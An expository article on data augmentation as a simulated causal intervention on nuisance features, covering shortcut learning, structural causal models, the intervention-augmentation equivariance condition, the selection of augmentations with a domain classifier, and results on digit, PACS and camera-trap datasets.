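# Data augmentation as simulated causal intervention on nuisance features

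## Background: shortcuts, causal graphs and interventions

Data augmentation adds altered copies of examples to a machine-learning model's training data. For an image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, the copies may be mirrored, rotated or recoloured versions of the originals. One line of research explains why this helps in terms of cause and effect. On this account, an alteration helps when it imitates an intervention in the world on something that has no bearing on the right answer. For example, an alteration might imitate changing the scenery behind an animal and taking the photograph again.

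The usual example of a shortcut is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A neural network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) had already reported similar failures in a commercial image-recognition service, tested on a few photographs of cows. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach scene, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another, its most specific animal label was "mammal".

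### Why plain training learns the landscape

Plain training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, picks the rule $f$ with the lowest average error on the training data:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c(y_i, f(x_i))$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples, $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ is its label and $c$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The formula doesn't depend on which part of the picture the answer comes from. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, a rule based on the landscape would have the same error as a rule based on the animal.

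Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a small example of such a tie. In their training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer followed this pattern. Exposing the shortcut requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses pictures from a setting with different statistics, because new pictures from the same source would follow the same pattern.

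Real collections do contain a few cows on sand. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) objects that if grass appears in only 80% of cow pictures, a single dataset already shows that grass is not what makes a cow, though it admits that so strict a standard could also throw out real features of cows if some pictures labelled "cow" contained none. A network that recognised every animal perfectly would have a lower error than one that relied on the ground, but the ground is much easier to recognise. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) calls background colour a very easy signal whose use barely hurts the training error, and *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) builds that imbalance into a numerical version of the example by multiplying the animal signal by 0.01 and the background signal by 1.

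Sometimes an irrelevant feature predicts the training labels better than the relevant one. Arjovsky and colleagues constructed such a case by training networks to classify handwritten digits as low (0–4) or high (5–9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape could give at most 75% accuracy. They then coloured each digit red or green to agree with the resulting labels 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets but 17.1% on the test set, far below the 50% expected from guessing, while a network trained on greyscale digits scored 73.0% on the test set.

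### Features and the graph behind them

A causal feature is one that a stable mechanism ties to the label, whether the feature causes the label or results from it. The animal's shape is a causal feature, since a cow has the same shape in a pasture and on a beach. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this stability with weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of altitudes, but temperature should depend on altitude in nearly the same way in both, because the physics is the same.

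A nuisance feature is one that can change without changing the correct label, such as the landscape or the height of the camera. A spurious feature is a nuisance feature that is correlated with the label in the training data. The landscape is spurious in this sense, but camera height is not, unless photographers tend to shoot camels from a particular height. A shortcut is a learned rule that predicts the label from a spurious feature. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, point out that standard statistical learning offers no way to make these distinctions, because any feature that carries information about the label can be used to predict it. They instead use causation, and call an association spurious when it comes from confounding and not from a causal path.

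A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) presents Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two variables are correlated, either one affects the other or a third variable affects both. The correlation alone does not reveal which. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) suggests the country where the photograph was taken as the confounder in the cow and pasture example, since Switzerland has both more cows and more green pasture.

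A structural causal model writes such a story down as a list of equations, each of which computes one variable from its direct causes and some noise. A slightly shortened form of the model that Ilse and colleagues use is:

$$\begin{aligned} C &:= U_C && \text{(country)}\\ Y &:= f_Y(C, U_Y) && \text{(animal, the label)}\\ B &:= f_B(C, U_B) && \text{(landscape)}\\ S &:= f_S(Y, U_S) && \text{(shape of the animal)}\\ X &:= f_X(S, B, U_X) && \text{(image)} \end{aligned}$$

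The $U$ terms are independent random influences. The sign $:=$ means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so we cannot rearrange the equation as we would in ordinary algebra. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

A criterion called d-separation uses the graph to show where correlation can come from. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. It carries correlation through intermediate causes and common causes unless one of them is held fixed. If two arrows on the path meet head to head, the path is closed unless the variable where they meet, or something it affects, is held fixed. Two paths connect the landscape to the label. The path $B \rightarrow X \leftarrow S \leftarrow Y$ is closed at the image. The path $B \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$, through the country, is open and produces all of the correlation.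 Using only Swiss photographs would hold the country fixed and close this path, so the landscape would give no information about the animal.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention sets a variable from outside the system. In the equations, $do(b)$ replaces the equation for the landscape with $B := b$, and in the graph it deletes every arrow into $B$. This breaks the path between the landscape and the label that runs through the country, so the landscape is now independent of the label.

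Suppose half the photographs come from Switzerland and half from Egypt. In Switzerland 90% of the animals are cows and 90% of the landscapes are pasture; in Egypt both figures are 10%; and within each country the animal and the landscape are unrelated. Someone who merely observes a pasture can infer that the photograph is Swiss with probability 0.9, so the chance of a cow is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If someone instead puts pasture behind every animal, the pasture is no evidence about the country, and the chance of a cow is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. In symbols:

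$$P(Y \mid b) = \sum_c P(c \mid b)\,P(Y \mid c), \qquad P(Y \mid do(b)) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(Y \mid c) = P(Y)$$

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) treats an image of a cow on a beach as a sample from a distribution in which someone has intervened on the background. Physically intervening is laborious because, as Ilse and colleagues remark, one would have to move a cow to a desert.

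Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues call an intervention hard when it sets a variable to a constant, and soft when it changes the function or the noise that produces the variable. Placing a randomly chosen landscape behind each animal is soft in this sense. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) likewise counts drawing a variable from a chosen distribution, independently of the others, as a soft intervention. But *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) uses "soft" only for interventions that let the variable's original causes still influence it, which would make the random landscapes hard. Random landscapes cut the arrow from country to landscape completely. Paying photographers to look for unusual scenery also changes the mechanism but leaves that arrow in place. Swiss photographers would still find more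 grass than Egyptian ones, so some of the correlation would survive.

A counterfactual describes how one particular example would have differed under a change, such as how a given photograph would have looked had the landscape been desert and everything else the same. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen work through a numerical case with $Y := 3X + U$, where $U$ is noise with mean 0 and variance 1. If we observe $X = 2$ and $Y = 6.5$, the noise must have been 0.5. Setting $X$ to 1 and keeping that noise gives $Y = 3.5$. An intervention that sets $X$ to 1 without reference to any observed case gives a spread of values around 3, because the noise varies.

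For a photograph, the noise includes the animal's markings and pose. Intervening to set the background to desert yields pictures of cows with various markings and poses, whereas the counterfactual shows this cow, in this pose, with sand behind it. The camera recorded only one version of the scene, so nobody can observe the counterfactual, and an edited image is always an estimate of it.

### Causal and anticausal prediction

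In the model above, the arrow runs from the label to the picture, so the classifier predicts a cause from its effect. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call this anticausal prediction. Their example is recognizing a handwritten digit, where a person intends to write a 7 and the intention causes the hand movements that produce the image. Causal prediction runs from cause to effect, as in their example of predicting from a genomic sequence how the cell will splice it. The cellular machinery works in much the same way on whatever sequence it receives.

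The direction determines which quantity stays stable. In causal prediction, a change in the mix of inputs gives no reason to expect a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each label given the input. In anticausal prediction the stable quantity is $P(X \mid Y)$, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}$$

so the right prediction generally shifts when the labels become more or less common. Some tasks run both ways at once. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) gives the medical case, in which risk factors are causes of a disease and diagnostic tests pick up its effects.

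Researchers disagree about which description fits animal photographs. Ilse and colleagues treat them as anticausal. In a dialogue appended to Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, one speaker argues that the picture causes the label, because a person produced the label by looking at the picture. The two positions are about different variables, the animal's species and the label the annotator chose. The animal's shape is a causal feature under either view.

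### Two explanations of augmentation

People usually explain augmentation without referring to causes. Ilse and colleagues quote two typical explanations, that it artificially enlarges the labelled dataset and that it reduces overfitting, the tendency of a flexible model to fit accidents of its training examples. Learning theory gives this some support. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a standard bound in which the error on new examples exceeds the training error by at most a term that shrinks as the training set grows relative to the flexibility of the model. But the bound assumes that the new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Adding a thousand images of cows on grass makes a classifier more reliable on such images without helping it recognise cows on beaches. This fits the observation by Geirhos and colleagues that opportunities for shortcuts rarely disappear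 when a dataset gets bigger.

On the causal explanation, whether an alteration helps depends on which variable it changes. Mirroring every photograph doubles the dataset but leaves every cow on grass. Giving each animal a random landscape makes the landscape independent of the animal, as the intervention would. Ilse and colleagues propose random changes of colour as an easier approximation. They argue that each altered copy is something like a counterfactual, and that many random copies of each picture can stand in for the data an intervention would have produced, provided that altering the finished image has the same result as intervening before the image was formed.

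Routine augmentation may fall well short of this. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs from ten camera traps, which are fixed cameras that passing animals set off, and used random cropping, flipping and colour distortion throughout. The classifier's error rate was 19.06% at the locations it had trained on and 41.04% at nine new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping the pictures to a box around each animal lowered these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at the new locations. A large gap therefore remained despite the augmentation, though these figures don't measure how much the augmentation helped. Colour distortion, for example, leaves background objects such as a familiar rock in the picture. Research on the problem continues, and *WildIng* (2026) uses camera-trap images from African savanna and the American Southwest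 to test recognition across regions.

Another way to address the same correlation, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, is to compare several training sets and look for relationships that hold equally in all of them. A link between cows and grass that holds 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another can then be identified as spurious. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses that this method depends on the spurious correlations varying between the training sets. Augmentation can work with a single training set, but someone must already know that the landscape does not matter.

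### Label-preserving and label-flipping edits

A label-preserving edit changes a nuisance feature and keeps the label. For example, changing the background of a cow photograph from pasture to sand leaves the label as "cow". A label-flipping edit changes the causal features just enough to change the label and keeps everything else. Replacing the cow with a camel in the same pasture, for instance, changes the label to "camel". Adding one edited copy of each photograph to a collection of 200 produces a collection of 400.

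| | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Camel on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Copies from label-preserving edits | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Copies from label-flipping edits | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Originals plus either set of copies | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

After either edit, grass appears with cows exactly half the time. In the graph, the label-preserving edit breaks the path at the arrow from country to landscape, and the label-flipping edit breaks it at the arrow from country to animal.

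Both edits give the same counts, but they require different knowledge. To swap landscapes, the editor must know that landscapes are irrelevant, and any spurious feature the swap leaves alone, such as an ear tag on every cow, stays correlated with the label. Turning cows into camels requires knowing what makes a cow a cow. Whatever the editor leaves in place then appears with both labels, even if the editor never noticed it. Unfortunately, so does any part of the cow that the editor forgets to change.

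Researchers have made both kinds of edit to text. Kaushik and colleagues paid people to reverse the verdicts of film reviews without making unnecessary changes, after which a film's genre no longer predicted the verdict. They also describe earlier work in which Lu and colleagues (2018) swapped gendered words, changing "he" to "she" in a sentence about a doctor who is late. This swap preserves the label in any task where gender should not matter.

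The names are easy to confuse. The rewritten reviews are called "counterfactually-augmented data" (CAD), and gender swapping is called "counterfactual data augmentation" (CDA). The survey by Kaddour and colleagues discusses the label-flipping rewrites under the same heading as augmentations that change only background or style. A result reported for "counterfactual augmentation" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which features the edit changed and whether the label changed too.

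## When an augmentation is equivalent to an intervention

Recolouring the grass in a finished photograph is a different act from spreading sand over the pasture before taking the picture. Ilse and colleagues set out a condition under which the two have the same result. Their full model has one more variable than the shortened version given earlier, because it separates the domain from the features that the domain produces. A domain is a setting that supplies some of the examples, such as one kind of landscape or one style of drawing. Without its noise terms, the model is:

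$$\begin{aligned} d &:= f_D(c) && \text{(domain)}\\ y &:= f_Y(c) && \text{(label)}\\ h_d &:= f_{H_d}(d) && \text{(features caused by the domain)}\\ h_y &:= f_{H_y}(y) && \text{(features caused by the label)}\\ x &:= f_X(h_d, h_y) && \text{(image)} \end{aligned}$$

In the animal example, the hidden confounder $c$ is the country, $d$ is the type of landscape, $h_d$ is the landscape's colours and textures, and $h_y$ is the animal's shape. The training data include each example's image, label and domain but not $h_d$ or $h_y$, so nobody can delete the nuisance features $h_d$ directly. These features correlate with the label through the path $h_d \leftarrow d \leftarrow c \rightarrow y$.

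Two interventions would break this path. Moving the cow to a desert is $do(d)$, which deletes the arrow from the country to the landscape. Leaving the cow where it is and covering the grass with sand is $do(h_d)$, which deletes the arrow from the domain to its features. Augmentation is meant to imitate $do(h_d)$.

Ilse and colleagues prefer a "noise intervention", which gives $h_d$ a random value, because setting it to a fixed value would require knowing its current value. For example, an editor can brighten a photograph by a random amount without measuring its brightness, but would have to measure every photograph to make them all equally bright. Some methods estimate $h_d$ and then standardise it, but Ilse and colleagues report that these seem to perform worse than random changes.

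### The condition

An augmentation, written $\text{aug}$, matches an intervention when

$$\text{aug}(f_X(h_d, h_y)) = f_X(do(h_d), h_y)$$

The left side describes altering an image after it forms, and the right side describes changing $h_d$ before the image forms. Ilse and colleagues call the equality of the two sides intervention-augmentation equivariance and require it for every alteration the augmentation can make. Since $h_y$ is the same on both sides, an alteration that damages the animal's shape fails the condition.

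When the condition holds, each altered image is one that the intervention could have produced, and its label is still correct. If the new value of $h_d$ also doesn't depend on the old one, then $h_d$ is independent of the label in the altered data. A classifier trained on the altered photographs can then learn what it would have learned from photographs of pastures that had been physically rearranged.

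Ilse and colleagues show that the condition holds for a large class of augmentations called group actions. A group is a set of changes, such as the turns of a wheel, in which any two changes combine into another and every change has a reverse. Write $g \cdot x$ for the result of applying the change $g$ to $x$. The argument assumes that changing the image has the same effect as changing both sets of features before the image forms. It also assumes that the change has no effect on the label's features, so $g \cdot h_y = h_y$. Then:

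$$\begin{aligned} \text{aug}(x) &= g \cdot f_X(h_d, h_y) \\ &= f_X(g \cdot h_d,\; g \cdot h_y) \\ &= f_X(g \cdot h_d,\; h_y) \\ &= f_X(do(h_d), h_y) \end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the first assumption, and the third line uses the second assumption. The last line only renames $g \cdot h_d$ as the value the intervention sets.

Hue is a simple example. It is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°, so a change of hue is a rotation. Rotating the hue of a red digit by 120° gives the same picture as if the digit had been written in green ink, and its shape does not change. Rotating the whole picture and shuffling its red, green and blue channels are also group actions.

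Medical slides are a realistic example. Hospitals dye tissue samples slightly differently, so the colour of the stain reveals where a slide came from. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) randomly shifted the stain colours in the training slides for a tumour detector. A technician could have produced much the same slides by using more or less dye. The detector was 90.5% accurate on slides from new hospitals, compared with 75.3% for the best other method they tried.

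An augmentation can meet the condition and still simulate an intervention that is too weak. If the angle of a hue rotation is drawn uniformly from the full circle, every final hue is equally likely regardless of the original, so hue gives no information about the domain. Rotations of at most 30° in either direction also meet the condition, but they leave red digits between −30° and 30° and green ones between 90° and 150°, so a classifier could still tell them apart perfectly by hue.

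A photograph of a cow is a harder case, because rotating the hue of the whole picture recolours the cow as well as the grass, whereas changing the landscape would affect only the grass. The edit is harmless only if coat colour isn't one of the features that identify the animal.

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, are more sceptical about editing finished images. They argue, correctly, that rotation and scaling cannot separate an object's colour from its shape, because a rotated red digit is still red. They also classify several common manipulations as interventions on the image, $do(X)$, which would stop both the digit's shape and its colour from affecting the image. But in their equation the edited image is a function of the original, so the digit's shape still affects the edited image unless the edit hides that shape.

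Their experiments on three sets of digits with misleading colours or textures gave mixed results. CutMix, which assembles pictures from patches of others, scored below plain training on all three (43.7% against 69.8% on one). AugMix, which blends several altered versions of the same picture, beat plain training on two. The comparison doesn't include random hue, where the case for the condition is clearest.

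### Counting the correlation that remains

In the earlier collection of 200 photographs, 90 of the 100 cows stand on grass and 90 of the 100 camels on sand. A rule that looks only at the background is right for 180 of the 200 pictures, or 90%. Now add one copy of each picture, with a coin toss deciding between grass and sand. The rule is right for about half of the copies, so it is right for 280 of the 400 pictures, or 70%. With $k$ random copies of each picture, its accuracy is

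$$\frac{0.9 + 0.5k}{1 + k}$$

With four copies the figure is 58%, and with nine it is 54%. Adding more copies brings it closer to 50%, but it can't reach 50% while the originals remain in the collection. Training on the random copies alone would bring it to 50%.

The lower figure matters because plain training favours whichever rule makes fewer errors. Suppose a network can recognise the animal itself 85% of the time. The background rule is better on the original collection, at 90%, but worse once one random copy of each picture is added, at 70%. The background would still help somewhat with unclear animals, so a network that combines both kinds of evidence would still use it to some extent.

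Adding just one copy of each picture with the opposite background, as in the earlier table, lowers the background rule's accuracy to 50%, because the rule is right for only 20 of those copies. Unlike the coin toss, this requires knowing each original's background. Adding too many opposite copies reverses the correlation. With two for each picture, the background rule is right for only 220 of the 600 pictures, and the reverse rule, that grass means camel, is right 63% of the time.

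These counts apply when the copies have the same kinds of background as the originals. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022) tested a different kind of copy. They gave handwritten digits foreground and background colours that depended on the digit, then added the original black-and-white pictures to the training data. Plain training on the combined data reached 13.3% accuracy on test digits with random colours, barely above the 10% from guessing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network had memorised the colours despite the added pictures.

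The animal example suggests why this could happen. A copy with a blank background forces the network to recognise the animal, but only when the background is blank. In the other pictures, grass still goes with cows 90% of the time, so a network can learn to use the landscape when there is one and the animal when there isn't.

Wang and colleagues then added a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs for the two versions of a digit:

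$$\text{average error} + \lambda \times \text{average difference between } f(x) \text{ and } f(\text{aug}(x))$$

With the penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, accuracy rose to 96.9% on the same training pictures. A network that gives identical answers for the coloured and uncoloured versions of every digit cannot be relying on colour.

They also prove a general result for edits that leave the causal features unchanged. Suppose that such edits, applied one after another, can turn any picture into any other picture with the same causal features. Then, among classifiers that give the same output before and after every edit, one with the lowest error in a single domain also has the lowest possible worst-case error across all domains that share the same causal mechanism. The requirement on the edits is demanding, but the experiment with digits succeeded with far fewer edits than it calls for.

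### A test with known features

Photographs aren't labeled with their $h_d$ and $h_y$, so Ilse and colleagues first used artificial data in which they knew both. The confounder, the domain, the target, $h_d$ and $h_y$ were each a list of five numbers, connected by random linear equations with a little noise. They used linear regression to predict the sum of the five target numbers from the ten features.

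In the training data, the confounder made the domain's features informative about the target. For the test data, the researchers drew the domain independently, which removed this connection. Their augmentation added a random number between −10 and 10 to some of the features. The input was the ten features side by side, so changing the input was the same as changing the features.

Adding noise to all five domain features and none of the label's features gave the regression the same error as one that used only the label's features. The noise makes the original values unreliable without erasing them, so the regression gives more weight to the clean features.

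Adding noise to the label's features increased the error, as expected. But when at least three of the five domain features also had noise, the error was still lower than with plain training on all ten features. An augmentation can therefore violate the condition and still help, provided it removes more of the misleading signal than of the useful signal. The threshold of three applies to these equations and noise levels, and there is no reason to expect the same proportion in images.

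### Choosing augmentations with a domain classifier

For real images, someone must decide which augmentations to use. Ilse and colleagues automate part of this decision. They start with ten common transformations: brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, rotation, translation (shifting the picture sideways or vertically), scale, shear, and vertical and horizontal flips. The procedure then has three steps:

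1. Divide the images from the training domains into a training set and a validation set.
2. Apply one transformation to the training set, train a classifier to predict the domain of each image, and record its accuracy on the validation set. Repeat this for every transformation.
3. Keep the transformation that gives the lowest domain accuracy, averaged over five runs, and any others within its standard error.

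A transformation that makes the domain hard to recognise has presumably weakened the arrow from $d$ to $h_d$. Ilse and colleagues found that the procedure could also choose between different strengths of the same transformation, which matters for cases like the 30° hue rotation. The procedure needs no images from the test domain, but it needs at least two training domains and a record of which domain each image came from.

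It also needs a good initial list. *Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping* (Gajewski, Xiao and Mazaheri, 2026) describes augmentation in general as a way of putting prior knowledge into a dataset, and here that knowledge goes into the list.

The domain classifier never uses the task label, so the procedure cannot detect whether a transformation has also damaged $h_y$. For instance, in the cow and camel dataset, the landscape can be predicted from the animal alone with 90% accuracy. An augmentation that hid the landscape perfectly and left the animal visible would therefore leave domain accuracy at 90%. Blacking out the whole picture would reduce it to 50%, so the procedure would select that augmentation, even though it is useless for the task. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they usually cannot check whether an augmentation changes all of $h_d$ or whether it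 also changes some of $h_y$.

### Results on digits and drawings

Ilse and colleagues tested the procedure on three image collections. The first was a version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It had four domains, with digits rotated by 0°, 30°, 60° or 90°. They trained on three domains and tested on the fourth. The procedure selected rotation every time, and they then rotated each training digit by a random angle between 0° and 360°.

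Average accuracy was 95.9%, compared with 85.7% for plain training. The gain was largest at the two extreme angles, where plain training reached 75.4% (0°) and 79.6% (90°). A conditional domain-adversarial network (CDANN), which is trained to learn features that do not reveal the domain, averaged 88.3%.

This is close to an ideal case for augmentation. Apart from the mix of digits, the angle is the only visible difference between the domains, and the full circle of rotations includes the angle reserved for testing. But an upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so rotation can also change the features that determine the label.

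The second dataset was Arjovsky and colleagues' red and green digits, in which colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. The procedure selected hue and translation augmentations. Test accuracy rose from 17.1% to 74.1%, close to the 75% limit set by the randomly flipped labels. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), their method for comparing training sets, reached 66.9%, even though its settings had been tuned on test data.

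The graph is different here because the label affects the colour directly. Colour is not a causal feature, though, since the strength of this effect varies between training sets. Ilse and colleagues argue that the same reasoning still applies.

The domain classifier had very little information in this test. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, while shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both. Colour therefore agrees with shape in 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the first set and, by the same calculation, 70% of the second. Nothing else distinguishes the two sets, so even the best possible domain classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time. This may be why the procedure also selected translation, although moving a digit does not change its colour.

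The third collection, PACS, has 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object, such as dogs and guitars. Its four domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Ilse and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The procedure selected changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

Average accuracy on the unseen style was 74.9%, compared with 67.1% for plain training and 73.4% for the best of eight other methods. Much of the gain came from the sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%. The sketches are black lines on white, so a network that relies on colour does badly on them. Several of the other methods did better on cartoons and photographs.

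The colour changes probably didn't work by hiding the domain, however, because a cartoon with altered colours is still obviously a cartoon.

PACS may not be a good test of the confounding explanation. Wang and colleagues distinguish between tests in which a misleading correlation disappears and tests in which the new pictures simply look different, and they put PACS in the second group. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) similarly observe in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* that a single classifier can perform well in every domain of the usual image benchmarks, which helps explain why plain training is hard to beat on them. More varied training pictures could explain the improvement on sketches without any confounder.

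Wang and colleagues also found evidence on PACS that adding copies may not be enough. They used a generative model to redraw the training pictures in one another's styles. Plain training averaged 85.5% accuracy without these copies and 85.7% with them. When they added their penalty for inconsistent outputs, the average rose to 88.4%.

These scores are higher than those of Ilse and colleagues because Wang and colleagues used a larger network, ResNet-50. The older comparisons between methods also no longer hold. IRM and CDANN both beat plain training when Ilse and colleagues compared them using AlexNet, but a table in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists them at 83.5% and 82.6% on PACS, behind plain training at the same 85.5%.

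Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance*, write that models trained on images and text together, such as CLIP, have fundamentally changed this area of research. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports 86.2% accuracy on the sketches for CLIP without training on PACS, and 89.2% after adapting it to the test images. The results of Ilse and colleagues are therefore useful mainly for comparing augmentations on the same network.

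### Why keeping the label is not enough

A common rule of thumb is that any augmentation is safe if it keeps the label correct. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after it is darkened, tilted or turned upside down, so by this rule all ten transformations should be safe for PACS. Ilse and colleagues tested applying all ten together.

| Test accuracy (%) | Plain training | Selected augmentations | All augmentations |
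|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7 | 95.9 | 70.5 |
| Coloured digits | 17.1 | 74.1 | 65.4 |
| PACS | 67.1 | 74.9 | 58.8 |

Using all the augmentations was worse than using only the selected ones on all three datasets, and worse than training without augmentation on two of them. It was not worse than training without augmentation on the coloured digits, because colour had hurt performance so much there and the full list includes random hue changes.

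Some of the loss may be unrelated to causal features. Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, found that random augmentations can conflict with one another and distort what a network has already learned, much as training on a new task can erase what it learned from an old one. But Ilse and colleagues observed a drastic drop on PACS from random rotation alone. They suggest that a network trained without rotation uses the fact that animals and people are usually upright.

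A giraffe's neck, for example, points upwards in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, whereas a guitar's neck can point in any direction. If an image shows a long neck lying sideways, a guitar is the better guess. After random rotation, giraffes' necks point in every direction too, so the network can no longer use the neck's direction to tell the two apart, even though every label is still correct.

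Upright posture therefore resembles both kinds of feature defined earlier. Like a nuisance feature, it can change without changing the correct label. But gravity ties it to the kind of object in every style of picture, as a stable mechanism does for a causal feature. The equivariance condition rules out rotation here because posture belongs to $h_y$, which must stay the same. For the rotated digits, whose angle came from the domain, rotation was the best transformation available. Rotation and flipping leave the shape of a horse or camel unchanged, as Wang and colleagues say, but their example overlooks posture.

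Useful features can also depend on the domain. Gao and colleagues studied camera traps, where each camera is a domain and always photographs the same background. The number of trees in the background is irrelevant, but the type of habitat, such as savanna or rainforest, helps to identify the animal, especially in a blurred picture. For example, a blurred animal in a Guatemalan rainforest is very unlikely to be an African elephant.

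To test this, they cut out the animals and pasted them onto other backgrounds from the training cameras. They scored each classifier with macro F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives every species equal weight and penalises both missed animals and false identifications. On photos from new cameras, the score was 30.2 without augmentation, 34.7 with backgrounds from any training camera, and 36.5 with backgrounds only from cameras that had also photographed the same species, which roughly preserves the habitat. For recognising birds from sound recordings, the scores were 27.8 without augmentation, 33.7 with background noise from any region, and 37.8 with noise from the same region.

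Randomising the whole background was thus better than doing nothing in both tests, but it discarded useful information. Gao and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, adding training domains does not reduce this loss. Choosing the augmentation that minimises a domain classifier's accuracy would probably select the worse option here, because backgrounds from anywhere make the camera harder to identify than backgrounds from a suitable habitat.

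## When augmentation reduces confounding bias in a linear model

So far the pictures have been effects of their labels. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, study the opposite arrangement, in which the input causes the outcome and a hidden confounder affects both. They write the outcome as

$$Y = f(X) + \xi$$

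where $f$ is the true effect of the input and the residual $\xi$ collects everything else, including the confounder's contribution. Plain training estimates $f$ badly here because $\xi$ is correlated with $X$.

Suppose we want to know how much fertiliser raises a farm's harvest. The records list how much fertiliser and fence paint each farm used. Wealthy farms use more of both, and they also have better irrigation, which raises the harvest. Nobody recorded wealth, so it is a hidden confounder. The paint has no effect on the harvest.

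### Augmentation as a soft intervention

Let $GX$ be the input after a random change $G$ that doesn't change the value of $f$, so $f(GX) = f(X)$. Randomly altering the recorded amount of paint is one such change. Akbar and colleagues point out that training on the altered records is then the same as training on data from a soft intervention. If someone had really repainted the fences at random before the harvest, the outcome would have been $f(GX) + \xi = f(X) + \xi$, the same as without the repainting, so the pairs $(GX, Y)$ have the same distribution in both cases.

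This requirement is simpler than the equivariance condition of Ilse and colleagues, which involves the process that forms the image. Here we only need to know something that $f$ ignores. But the intervention is soft and may leave much of the confounding in place. For example, wealthy farms still use more fertiliser after the repainting.

### A worked example

Write $c$ for wealth, $X_1$ for fertiliser and $X_2$ for paint, and let

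$$X_1 = c + n_1, \qquad X_2 = c + n_2, \qquad Y = X_1 + c + n$$

where $c$, $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The true weights on fertiliser and paint are (1, 0), and the residual is $\xi = c + n$. With unlimited data, the error in plain regression's weights is

$$b = \Sigma^{-1} v = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 \\ 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

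Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $v$ contains each input's covariance with $\xi$. Plain regression therefore gives the weights (1.33, 0.33). It gives paint a positive weight because paint predicts wealth.

Akbar and colleagues measure the harm from confounding bias by the causal excess risk, or causal error for short. If someone assigned fertiliser and paint to farms without regard to wealth, but in the same combinations as in the data, the causal error would be the extra squared error from predicting those farms' harvests with the estimated weights instead of the true ones. It equals $b^\top \Sigma\, b$, which here is $2b_1^2 + 2b_1b_2 + 2b_2^2$.

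Now add random noise to the paint records.

| Variance of the noise on paint | Weight on fertiliser | Weight on paint | Causal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The causal error falls from 0.67 to 0.50, but the weight on fertiliser gets worse. Once paint stops being a useful clue to wealth, the regression relies more on fertiliser as a clue, so it now overstates the effect of fertiliser by 50% rather than 33%. Augmentation has reduced the overall bias without identifying the effect of fertiliser, and more noise or more data would not help, because that effect still cannot be distinguished from the effect of wealth in the altered records.

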